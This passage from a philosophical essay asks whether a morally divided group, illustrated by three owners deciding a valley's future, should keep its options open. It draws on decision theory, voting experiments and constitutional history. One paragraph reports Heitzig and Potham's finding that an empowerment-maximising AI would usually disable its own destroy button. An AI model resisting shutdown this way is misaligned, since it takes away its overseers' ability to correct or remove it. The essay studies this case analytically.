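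Their main evidence is that some disagreements persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. This is weak evidence about ideal conditions, which nobody has observed. But the owners don't live in ideal conditions, so it is a good reason for them not to count on agreeing next year. Leibo and colleagues go further and refuse to assume that people will agree even on questions of fact. That seems excessive for the valley, where all three owners could find out by drilling whether the ground is rock or clay.

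If moral views don't converge, waiting may never reveal which values to follow, and the dam calculation loses much of its point. The best remaining argument for flexibility is that people who will never agree can live together more peacefully if no decision is final. MacAskill wants to keep futures open so that society can find a very good one, while Leibo and colleagues want arrangements that still work if there is no single such future to find. Both aims can support the same sunset clause, but they differ on when a society should stop keeping its options open. A society looking for a very good future should commit once it finds one, whereas a society managing permanent disagreement might never have a reason to commit.

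### A means or the aim itself

In the dam calculation, flexibility is valuable only as a means. Waiting is worth 4 at even odds because the owners will build if they learn that their values favour the dam. If they had already resolved never to build, waiting would be worth −1. Likewise, in Kreps's formula, an option that isn't the best under any future taste adds nothing to a menu's value. People who value flexibility only as a means should give it up once they know what they want.

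By contrast, a council that valued flexibility for its own sake would have some reason to refuse the dam even after all three owners had come to favour it, because building it always removes options. The council might go on paying the company's fee every year. One reason to value options in themselves is that a person who chooses a life from several is freer than one who gets the same life with no alternative. But anyone who values them this way needs a measure of flexibility that doesn't depend on what people will do with it.

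Flexibility could also be a means for each member and an aim for the group. Ana wants to keep the dam possible, Ben the farmland and Chloe the wild valley. They might agree only to keep all three plans possible until the end of next year. If they wrote that into the charter and the council's officers turned down buyers because of it, flexibility would be a group value, even though no owner cared about it for its own sake. The council would then rank states of the world by how many of the three plans were still possible. So a group that starts with no shared ranking can acquire a limited one by deciding to keep its options open.

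Since the owners would hold this value only as a means, they should also write down when it lapses. It could end when they have learned enough to choose, or when they are unlikely to learn anything from another year. Ana has the most reason to insist on an end date, because every extension leaves the towns without a dam for another year.

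## Objections to flexibility as a group's aim, and replies

Once the owners have agreed on a list of three plans, their council can measure its flexibility by counting how many are still possible. Without a list, it is hard to tell which of two choices leaves more options open. A dam ends farming on the valley floor but creates a lake that people could use for fishing, irrigation or swimming. Anyone who wants groups to aim at flexibility in general needs a way to compare such sets of options.

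### Counting options

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, looked for a way to rank menus by how much freedom they offer, whatever anyone would do with it. They started from three conditions:

- Any two menus with a single option offer equal freedom.
- A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing a shared option from both, doesn't change how they compare.

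They proved that only one ranking meets all three conditions, and it simply counts the options. They call this principle "naive".

The valley example illustrates the proof. "Dam only" and "wild only" tie. Adding farmland to both makes "dam or farmland" tie with "wild or farmland", and the same step makes all two-plan menus tie. Two plans beat one by the second condition, so "dam or farmland" beats "dam only". Adding wild to both then shows that three plans beat two. But by the same reasoning, a choice between dams 50, 51 and 52 metres high offers more freedom than a choice between a dam and a wild valley.

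Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, tested which condition is responsible. If an extra option only has to leave freedom no lower than before, the only other possible ranking treats all menus as equally free. If, in addition, the third condition applies only to adding options, the count may stop at some number, so that, for example, all menus of four or more options tie. Neither change helps with the three dams. The first condition causes the problem because it treats options as interchangeable, which is reasonable if we know nothing about them, but the owners know a lot about dams.

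Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, had already argued that we can't add up what people are able to do without deciding how much each ability matters, a problem he calls "inescapably evaluational". He gives figures for 1984, when South Africa had an income per head of $2,340 and a life expectancy of 54 years, while Sri Lanka had $360 and 70 years. South Africans on average had more freedom to buy things and Sri Lankans had more freedom to avoid an early death, so which population had more freedom overall depends on how we weigh the two.

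Sen thinks that choosing can be valuable in itself. Someone who fasts and someone who has no food may eat equally little, but only the first has chosen this. If we take away the faster's food, she loses something, even though she was not going to eat it. This is a good argument that unused options can matter, but whether they do depends on what the options are. Taking away something inedible would make no difference to her fast.

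A group could get the values it needs from its members. Foster describes a ranking in which one menu is at least as free as another if its best option is at least as good under every preference the chooser might turn out to have. If we use the owners' three rankings as the preferences, adding a second dam that all three rank equal to the first doesn't make a menu freer. But "dam or farmland" and "dam or wild" are not comparable, because Ben does better with the first and Chloe with the second. This is Adler's Unanimity Rule applied to menus, and it has the same weakness. It always ranks a menu at least as high as any part of that menu, but the more widely preferences vary, the fewer other comparisons it allows. Most real choices close some options and open others, so a divided group will often get no answer from it.

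### Proposals to give everyone more options

Some writers on AI want AI systems to aim at giving other people options. The forum post *Reaction to "Empowerment is (almost) All We Need"* proposes that an AI should maximise the diversity of states in the universe and judge each act by whether it gives more options to the highest number of beings. The post addresses the problem of the three dams by asking for options that differ in kind, as a cat differs more from a chair than from a dog. But somebody has to judge how much options differ, and people may disagree. Chloe may think that two forests with different birds differ more than two reservoirs do, and Ana may disagree with her.

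The post also lists criticisms of a related goal, empowerment, which means increasing people's power over their own future. An AI with this goal might paralyse people to protect what they could do later, or forbid someone to retire to the mountains because that would waste their potential. A commenter on the post gives the theoretical case for empowerment. For someone patient enough, the first step toward almost any goal is to gain more control over the future, so an AI could help them without knowing what they want. The commenter concedes that real people are less patient, and that there may still be a "utility combination issue" when the AI serves more than one person.

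Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, try to solve the combination problem. For every goal a person might have, their AI estimates the chance C that the person would attain it, reduced for goals that take longer, without guessing which goal the person actually has. The person's power in bits, with the exponent they favour, is log₂ ΣC². Ignoring delays, someone certain to attain whichever of four goals they choose has 2 bits of power, while someone with an even chance at each has 0.

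More options don't always mean more power on this measure, because people make mistakes. In Heitzig and Potham's model, someone who gets the option they want 88% of the time when choosing between two gets it only about 60% of the time when choosing among six. Adding options beyond six would reduce their power. So one of Kreps's conditions, that extra options never make a menu worse, fails for people who choose badly from long menus.

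When Heitzig and Potham combine people's power, they give the most weight to those who have the least. With one setting of their formula, a person who can be sure of any of k goals adds 1/k² to a total that the AI tries to keep low. If each of the three owners has four such goals, the total is 3/16, or about 0.19. Suppose the AI could give Ana and Ben 16 goals each by cutting Chloe to two. The owners would have 34 attainable goals between them instead of 12, but the total would rise to about 0.26, so the AI would tend not to do this. With this setting, if four people have two goals each, no gain to three of them could make up for cutting the fourth to one. Heitzig and Potham admit that such strong protection may seem extreme, but defend it as a kind of minimal individual right.

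This is a serious answer to the complaint that nobody can add up freedom across people. But it is an aggregation rule, and it requires moral decisions about how far to protect the weakest and which goals to list. If the list contains a separate goal for each possible height of dam, anyone who can build dams counts as more powerful. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the choice of goals could go wrong. In an earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), they offered only a "cautious assessment" that such an objective might be safer than maximising utility directly.

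### The group gets only one choice

One could apply Kreps's formula to a group by putting its members in place of one person's possible future tastes. The members could be Ana and Ben from the example about Harsanyi's theorem, who each give their favourite 10, the other's favourite 0 and the mixed plan 7.

| Menu | Best option for Ana | Best option for Ben | Sum of the two | Highest total from a single plan |
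|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam or farmland | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Mixed plan only | 7 | 7 | 14 | 14 |
| All three | 10 | 10 | 20 | 14 |

By Kreps's formula, "dam or farmland" is worth 20, much more than the mixed plan. But a person in Kreps's model has only one taste when the time comes to choose, and can satisfy it. Ana and Ben will still have different tastes then, and the valley can't be both a reservoir and farmland. Whichever they pick, one of them gets 10 and the other gets nothing. They would do better if the mixed plan were their only option.

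The figure of 20 would be correct if each member could choose separately, as in the cases Hayek and Nozick considered. For shared decisions, a menu's value depends on how the group will choose from it. In Foster's extreme example, your mortal enemy will pick from your menu, so you should want one whose worst option is as good as possible, and extra options can only hurt you.

Members of a group can be in a milder version of this position. If the council can choose only between farmland and a wild valley, Ben gets farmland, his favourite, by two votes to one. If the dam is added as a third option and the council still votes on farmland against wild first, farmland wins that vote but then loses to the dam, because the owners' rankings form a cycle. Ben then ends up with the plan he likes least because the council had an extra option.

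The owners could prevent this by agreeing now to choose whichever plan has the highest total. Extra options would then never lower the total. But the owners would have to put their ratings on a common scale, which would give them a shared ranking of the plans, and a premise of the argument for flexibility was that they had no such ranking. Alternatively, each owner could work out what waiting is worth to them under the rule they expect the council to use. If they all favour waiting, they can agree to it without ranking anything as a group, as members with different estimates did in the dam calculation. Flexibility can therefore be a sensible means for a divided group, provided that its members have a fair idea of how the group will eventually choose.

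Giving one person more options can also leave another with fewer. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated assistant to help one person, the user, in a room of 25 squares that also contained a bystander and some movable boxes. They measured power by how strongly a person's actions affected what happened over the next three steps. When the assistant tried to maximise the user's power, the bystander ended up with less power than with an assistant that acted at random in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. Sometimes the assistant sat on the square the bystander was trying to reach, and sometimes it left the bystander boxed into a corner because freeing them did nothing for the user. These figures count any loss of power, however small, so they give little indication of how much power bystanders lost.

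Yang and colleagues then had the assistant maximise the sum of both people's power. Among the 106 layouts where helping only the user had reduced the bystander's power, the new goal increased the bystander's power in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals, and they admit that there is "no ground truth" about whom to favour. The simulations show that an assistant can take away a bystander's options while trying only to increase somebody else's, but they are weak evidence about councils.

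### When it pays to give up options

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people who bargain can gain by limiting their own options. Suppose the dam company would pay up to 100 for a lease and the owners would accept anything above 40. The company has good reason to offer 50 if the owners are free to accept it. But if the owners' charter forbids leases below 90 and they can't amend it in time, the company does best to pay 90.

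Members can use the same tactic on each other. Chloe could give her share to a trust that is barred from ever consenting to a dam, and the council would then have to do without the dam or buy her out. If Ana binds herself to the opposite position, the owners may reach no agreement. So a council that wants to stay flexible may have to forbid its members to make binding commitments.

Groups can also need protection from their own later decisions. When the relief fund that Ana and Chloe run made its plan, it valued its slower project at 6.3 and the quick one at 6, but a year later it switched to the quick one. By its original evaluation, the fund lost 0.3 by being free to switch. But suppose there might be an emergency in which the quick project would do 20 units of good instead of 10, which would be worth 12 by the original evaluation. If the fund has to choose between full freedom and a contract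 with no exceptions, it should stay free when the chance of an emergency is more than one in twenty.

A contract with an exception for emergencies would be better than either a rigid plan or an open one, as long as someone outside the relief fund could confirm the emergency. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006), by the economists Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos, studies the harder case of a person who expects to be tempted to overspend but will also learn things about their own needs that nobody else can check. Under fairly general conditions, the best arrangement is to require a minimum amount of saving and let the person decide freely about the rest. The relief fund could similarly set aside a fixed share of its money for slow projects and decide about the rest each year. This seems a better model for groups than either a rigid plan or an open one, at least where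 members can say in advance which kind of mistake they are likely to make.

A supporter of flexibility can reply that the fund never really had the option it gave up. *Nicolas Côté on measuring freedom* (2020), a blog post, quotes Côté's example of resolute Regina and weak-willed Willy, who have exactly the same options. On standard measures they must count as equally free, although Willy almost never carries out what he decides to do. Like Willy, the fund could always finish a two-year project in principle, but it needs a contract to be able to do so in practice.

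Commitments can also give other people options. Heitzig and Potham show that their AI would often commit in advance to how it will respond to people's choices, because people can achieve more when they know what it will do. Similarly, the towns downstream can't sensibly decide how high to build their levees while the council leaves its plans for the dam open.

### Voting on an experiment

The case for waiting assumes that a group will learn something and then use it. In *Learning While Voting* (2010), the economist Bruno Strulovici asked whether a majority would choose to learn enough. In his model, a group votes repeatedly between a safe policy with known effects and a risky one that suits only some members. Members can find out whether the risky policy suits them only while the group is trying it.

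Suppose the owners could farm the valley for a trial year. Each thinks there is a 40% chance that they would come to judge farming 10 points better than leaving the valley wild, and a 60% chance that they would judge it 10 points worse. Their reactions are independent, and the period after the trial matters as much as the trial.

The trial year has an expected value of 4 minus 6, or −2, for each owner. An owner who could decide alone would still run it, because afterwards she could continue if she liked farming and stop if she didn't. That choice is worth another 4 on average, which brings the total to 2.

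Under majority rule, an owner who likes farming can continue only if at least one of the others likes it too (a 64% probability). An owner who dislikes it has to continue if both of the others like it (a 16% probability). The later period is then worth 2.56 minus 0.96, or 1.6, instead of 4. The trial as a whole is worth −0.4, so all three owners vote against it, although any of them would have run it alone.

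Strulovici proved that this happens generally in his model. The group experiments less than any member would if that member controlled later decisions, and less than would be best for the members in total. It may even reject a risky policy that is better on average than the safe one, because members fear that a majority will keep the policy when it harms them or end it when it benefits them.

Letting any owner end the farming after a year, as in the lease that lapsed unless all three renewed it, would remove the fear of being trapped. But an owner who likes farming would then need both of the others to agree to continue, so the later period is worth only 0.64 and the trial looks even worse. A more promising remedy is to choose experiments to which members expect to react alike. If the owners knew they would all react alike, the trial would again be worth 2 to each of them. Groups should therefore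 find it easier to run experiments about shared facts, such as whether a levee holds, than about what their members will come to value. But a morally divided group has more need of experiments about values, which weakens the argument for flexibility.

### Who pays for waiting, and which options to close

Waiting suits Chloe because the valley stays wild in the meantime. If the council promises to keep every plan open until all three agree, she can make it wait as long as she likes by refusing to agree.

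The council can reduce this advantage by spending the valley's income on levees downstream, so that Ana loses less from delay and Chloe loses something. But the owners have to decide how much Ana's loss is worth, so they have to settle part of their moral disagreement even if they decide to postpone it.

Some options also seem worth closing. For example, the owners could drive out the valley families by poisoning their wells. Under Pattanaik and Xu's rule, this option adds as much freedom as any other. Kreps's formula gives it a positive value if some future owner might want to use it. A council that wanted to respect every possible future taste would therefore have a reason to keep the option open.

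Heitzig and Potham have a partial reply. Their AI would hesitate to give people the means to harm each other, because the victims would lose power and the formula protects whoever has least. On this view, concern for everyone's options is a reason to remove the option of poisoning wells. This reply covers many of the worst things people do, but not wrongs that leave the victim's options intact. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes hypothetical digital minds designed to enjoy serving people and never complain. Such minds might have every option they could want, so if creating them would be wrong, a lack of options can't fully explain why.

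### A small island

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse compare reaching an extremely good future to sailing to an uninhabited island. The crew is more likely to arrive if the island is large and close, if they navigate well, or if they can send out smaller boats. MacAskill and Moorhouse define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well humanity's future could go, and a near-best future as one with at least 90% of that value. They argue that the island is small, meaning that few possible futures are near-best.

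One of their reasons is that a future's value may be the product of several factors, so that doing badly on any one of them makes the total low. For example, if there were ten factors and a society achieved 80% of what was possible on each, it would get only about 11% of the possible value, so a society could be much better than ours and still miss most of the value it could have had.

Keeping options open may not help a group much if near-best futures are rare. Suppose one in a thousand of the futures open to a group is near-best, and the group will end up in one of them more or less by accident. If the number of near-best futures and the number of other futures both double, the group's chance of reaching a near-best one is still one in a thousand. To improve that chance, the group also has to get better at choosing.

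Time to reflect might bring agreement, but Forethought's essay gives a reason for doubt. Two people who start from the same spot and each walk ten metres will still be close together, but if they walk 100 miles, they may not be. Similarly, people with different views of what matters can agree to cure diseases and end extreme poverty, and then run out of improvements they both want. After that, pursuing the best future on one view may rule out the best future on the other. A group that waited in order to agree could end up more divided. The comparison doesn't show that this will happen, since people walking towards the same landmark get closer together, but it undermines the assumption that delay brings agreement.

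However, a small target is also a reason not to commit early. If the owners have little idea where the island is, they will almost certainly miss it if they pick a course today and weld the rudder. The essay also points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers tried to build something that flies. A group might likewise reach a narrow target if enough of its members try to find out what is best and act on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the most likely route to a mostly great future is that some people do this and then trade with those who want other things. Such trade requires the group to keep its options open, because people can't bargain over a choice that someone has already made.

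MacAskill's favoured intermediate state, viatopia, combines open options with a very low risk of catastrophe, room for many moral views, and careful reflection before major decisions. The objection therefore does little to weaken his position, but it is strong against a group that keeps its options open without trying to improve its judgment.

### An end state can keep changing

An end state need not be a finished society in which nothing happens, though people often reject end states because they imagine one. An aim can be satisfied by very many states, including ones where people move, quarrel, invent things and reform their institutions. Even a machine whose only goal was to turn everything into paperclips could achieve it however the paperclips moved afterwards. A group could similarly aim to prevent certain disasters and be indifferent among all the changing societies that avoid them.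 Since a state of the world includes its history, a single state can include a long period of experiment and reform.

This reply shows that choosing between an end state and flexibility is largely a matter of how wide a target to set. The owners could aim for a valley where nobody loses their house without consent and the towns are safe from floods. Farmland with levees and a wild valley with levees would both satisfy that aim, and the owners could alternate between them for centuries.

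A wide target that members really share is hard to find. All three owners might agree that the valley should "serve those who depend on it", but Ana would mean the towns, Ben the families and Chloe the animals, and they would disagree again as soon as someone drew up a plan. Agreeing on a phrase is useful only if people also agree on which actual states satisfy it. The owners could test this by asking each other about particular cases before they write the phrase into their charter.

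Flexibility can also become a fixed end. Heitzig and Potham worked out what their AI would do if it had a pause button and a destroy button. In most versions of the example, it leaves the pause button working unless people would press it too often or lose too much while the AI was paused. But it usually disables the destroy button, because its destruction would permanently reduce people's power. An agent whose final aim is to keep people's options open therefore has a reason to close one of them, the option of getting rid of the agent. A council with the same final aim would have a similar reason to stop its members from ever amending the part of the charter that sets this aim.

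### A means with limits

Two of the objections defeat flexibility as a group's only final aim. Because of the measurement problem, a group can't say which choice is more flexible until someone has decided which options matter, and the answer then depends mostly on those judgments. And because some options are better closed, the group must also care about something other than flexibility. Sen's example of fasting leaves room for a weaker view, on which having a choice is one good thing among several. A group could hold that view, but it would still have to decide how many years of flood risk the choice was worth.

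The problem of the single choice rules out using Kreps's formula to value a group's menu. Flexibility can still be useful as a means, because members can agree to wait if they know how the group will choose. The other objections affect how long to wait and what to do in the meantime. A charter clause that protects the owners' three plans should therefore set an end date, fix the rule for the final vote, and fund levees while the council waits.

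## Experiments and historical records on keeping options open

An end date in the owners' charter will help only if the owners let an option lapse when that date arrives. People seem to find that hard, even when the option is worth nothing to them.

### Doors that shrink

Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, tested this with a computer game. Players had 100 clicks and a choice of three doors, each leading to a room. A click inside a room paid a few cents, and moving to another room used up a click and paid nothing. All three rooms paid an average of three cents a click, so players who knew this had no financial reason to move. For some of the 157 players, the doors stayed available throughout. For the others, a door shrank with every click spent elsewhere and vanished for good after 15, unless they clicked on it in time to restore it.

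Players whose doors could vanish moved 16.7 times on average, against 7.5 for the rest. They gave up 14% of what they could have earned by staying in one room, while the others gave up 8%. Some of this moving could have been sensible exploration, because nobody had told the players what the rooms paid. So in a second experiment Shin and Ariely told some players that all the rooms paid the same on average. The threat of losing a door still made them move more. In a third experiment, charging three cents for each move didn't remove the effect either.

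A fourth experiment, with 91 players, let some of them bring back a vanished door for a fee of 0, 6 or 30 cents. If players were protecting their future flexibility, those who could restore a door for free had no reason to keep it from vanishing. They still moved 10.4 times on average, compared with 6.1 for players whose doors never vanished and 12.8 for players whose doors vanished for good. Shin and Ariely conclude that people mainly disliked watching an option disappear. But the experiment averaged fewer than 20 players per condition, so it may have been too small to detect an effect of free restoration.

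The rooms in this game never changed. If their payoffs or the players' tastes could change, keeping a room that looks useless today would make more sense, which is how option value arises. So the owners may still be right to wait, but they should distrust the urge to pay for waiting, especially when someone else sets the deadline. If the dam company said its offer would expire on Friday, even Ben, who ranks the dam last, might vote to pay for an extension.

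### Prints and posters

Keeping a choice open can also make people less content with what they chose. In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) taught Harvard students to take and print photographs. Each student made two prints and had to give one up. Some could swap the prints over the next few days, while others had to make a final choice. In later ratings from 25 students, the preference for the kept print over the other grew more among those who could not swap. Other students, asked only to predict their feelings, expected the chance to swap to make no difference.

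Students who knew their decision was final may have chosen more carefully, so in a second study students picked one of two art posters and learned only afterwards whether they could exchange it. Fifteen minutes later, students who couldn't exchange their poster ranked it an average of 0.7 places higher out of nine than before, while those who could exchange theirs ranked it no higher. When Gilbert and Ebert described this study to 89 other students, 66% said they would rather take part in the version that allowed exchanges.

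The samples were small (29 students re-ranked the posters after making a real choice), and the poster result only just reached statistical significance. Even if the effect is real, it is a weak moral reason to commit. The owners might end up happier with a dam because nothing could undo it, and Chloe would count that as part of the damage. The effect, if real, also makes people's later approval poor evidence that a permanent decision was right.

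### Voting on whether to go on

In Strulovici's model, a majority gives up on experiments too early. *Collective Experimentation* (Freer, Martinelli and Wang, 2019) tested an odd implication of the model on 96 students. Groups of three chose between a safe policy, worth 350 tokens to each member, and a risky one, worth 500 to winners and 50 to losers. Each member had an even chance of being a winner. A group could run up to two trial periods. In each, a winner who didn't yet know it had an even chance of finding out, and the whole group found out too. Losers were never told that they were losers. After the first trial the group voted on whether to continue, and after the second on whether to adopt the risky policy.

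Suppose that after the first trial one member knows she is a winner. In theory the other two should stop at once, because if they go on and one of them also turns out to be a winner, the two winners will impose the policy on the third. If there had been no news, the group should carry on, so one member's good news shortens the experiment.

| Known winners after the first trial | Groups that should stop, in theory | Groups that stopped |
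|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 41% |
| One | 100% | 33% |
| Two or three | 0% | 11% |

As good news accumulated, the groups became more willing to continue, which most people would expect but which contradicts the theory. The incentive to stop was weak, however. With one known winner, each of the others lost only about four tokens on average by continuing, assuming everyone later voted in their own interest.

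Other groups had no vote in the middle and had to run both trials. This should have raised total earnings, but Freer and colleagues estimate that these groups earned 14 tokens less than the 1,050 a group would have earned from the safe policy. Groups with the extra vote earned three tokens less than the safe policy. Both kinds of group wrongly adopted the risky policy in about 37% of the cases that reached the final vote with only one known winner. The vote in the middle ended some of these projects before anyone could make that mistake. The differences are small, but they suggest that flexibility has an advantage the theory leaves out, because an extra chance to stop is more useful to people who vote badly.

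Hudja, in *Essays on Experimental Economics and Innovation*, ran an experiment closer to Strulovici's model and compared groups with people who decided alone. In the cases analysed, everyone should eventually have given up on a reform. As the theory predicts, groups gave up earlier than individuals, and held out longer when more members had turned out to be winners. But both groups and individuals gave up sooner than the theory predicts. This is consistent with the other experiment, in which 41% of groups stopped after hearing nothing.

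The voting rule also affects how long a group will wait for information. Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues (2022), in *Individual and Collective Information Acquisition*, had people guess which of two equally likely states was true while a screen showed incoming evidence and the current odds. A right guess paid $2 and waiting cost 40 cents a minute. The three members of each group saw the same evidence and received the same payment, so in theory it shouldn't have mattered whether two or all three had to agree before the group could stop.

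| | Average confidence when deciding | Average wait in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 77% | 34 |
| Three people, majority | 73% | 23 |
| Three people, unanimity | 82% | 47 |
| Best policy in theory | 81% | 39 |

Groups that had to agree unanimously waited until their most demanding member was satisfied, which is enough to explain their patience. Groups that decided by majority were hastier than random groups of three drawn from the people who decided alone would have been. Reshidi and colleagues suggest that members may have hurried to vote before the other two settled the matter. Unanimity gave the best results even after accounting for the cost of waiting, but the members of these groups all wanted the same thing, unlike the owners.

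### How long constitutions last

A laboratory group lasts an hour or so, while a national constitution can bind people born long after its drafters died. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, gathered data on when constitutions began and ended and what they contained. Because many constitutions are still in force and their final lifespans are unknown, the researchers estimate the risk that a constitution will end at each age. In *Are constitutions like marriage* (2009), Elkins compares this to the risk of divorce among couples who are still together.

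Constitutions across all countries have lasted a mean of 17 years since 1789, according to one abstract of *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*. A summary of the later book by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, reports that only half last more than 19 years. (The publisher's page gives nine, probably by mistake.) Jefferson thought that every constitution should expire after 19 years.

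Wars and other crises put constitutions at risk, but design seems to matter too. Constitutions tend to last longer if many groups took part in adopting them and if they are specific and easy to amend. The effect of easy amendment seems to favor flexibility, since a country that can amend its constitution may not have to replace it.

But the finding is a correlation, and no one assigned amendment rules to countries at random. Countries whose citizens already trust each other may be more willing to allow easy amendment and also less likely to replace their constitutions. Kyriacou and López Velásquez (2015), in *An Examination of the Long-Term Determinants of Constitutional Endurance*, added geography, diversity and historical legacies to the model, which could affect both amendment rules and endurance. A country can also often make the same changes by amending its constitution or by replacing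 it, and only replacement counts as a death. So easy amendment may lengthen constitutions' lives partly because changes that would have been called replacements are called amendments instead. It is also hard to tell which constitutions are flexible. In 2015 Ginsburg and Melton examined amendment in 790 constitutions and found that the formal rules did not reliably predict how often countries made amendments.

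A constitution's long life doesn't make it a moral success either, and Elkins and his coauthors ask whether endurance is desirable. The United States Constitution has outlasted almost all others. Until 1808 it forbade both a congressional ban on the import of slaves and any amendment to that clause. We can't tell from a table of lifespans whether a collapse in 1800 would have been better or worse for the people imported as slaves.

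### Money with a fixed purpose

Somebody who leaves money to a charitable trust can bind other people to a specific purpose indefinitely. If that purpose becomes impossible, impracticable or illegal, courts in England and the United States may redirect the money to a similar one under the doctrine of cy-près, named after a Law French phrase meaning "as near as possible". Traditionally, courts could do this only if the donor also had a broader charitable aim.

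Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist who died in 1861, left money to create public sentiment against slavery and a smaller sum to help people who had escaped it. By the time the highest court in Massachusetts decided *Jackson v. Phillips* in 1867, the Thirteenth Amendment had abolished slavery. Jackson's heirs could have argued that the bequests no longer had a purpose. The court instead directed the first fund to the education of freed people in the South and the second to poor Black people in and around Boston.

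Jackson's instructions set a fixed goal and became obsolete once it was achieved, but the court could still use the money well because his aim was broader than his instructions. The doctrine isn't neutral, however. The same court refused to enforce Jackson's bequest for women's rights because it held that a campaign to change the law was not a charity. Judges also ask what the donor would have wanted, which can protect an objectionable purpose. Augustus Bacon, a senator from Georgia, left land to the city of Macon for a park that only white people could use. After the United States Supreme Court ruled in 1966 that the park could not remain segregated, the Georgia courts concluded that Bacon would have preferred no park to an integrated one. They refused to remove the racial condition, and the land went to his heirs.

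For the owners, this suggests writing the reasons for a commitment into the charter and saying who may revise it. Court records don't show how often fixed purposes fail, because they overrepresent trusts that ran into trouble. A trust that has paid for a village school for 200 years without problems rarely goes to court.

### Testing the moral claim

Almost none of this evidence bears directly on whether a morally divided group ought to keep its options open. The door game and the posters involve one person and no moral question, the voters disagreed about tokens, and no controlled comparison included constitutions or trusts. At most, the results help with design by supporting, for instance, an extra vote before a permanent decision and a firm rule about when to stop maintaining an option.

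A direct test would need many organised groups with real moral disagreements, such as community foundations deciding which local projects to fund. Researchers could randomly assign some to make decisions that lapse after five years and others to make decisions that stand unless nearly everyone agrees to change them. They would record every member's moral ranking at the start and end, and ask the people affected by the projects for theirs. When a group reversed a decision, they would find out whether its members had learned a fact or changed their values, or whether the side that made the decision had merely lost its majority. They would also record any losses caused by delay and who bore them.

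Scoring the results by each member's original ranking as well as the final one would be more informative than only asking members at the end how satisfied they were. If Gilbert and Ebert are right that people warm to decisions they can't undo, groups with binding decisions could report more satisfaction even if they had chosen no better. If flexible groups did better by nearly all the original rankings, members who disagreed about morality would each have a reason to favour flexibility. If they did better only by the final rankings, a defender of flexibility would still have to argue that the members' later views were wiser than their earlier ones.
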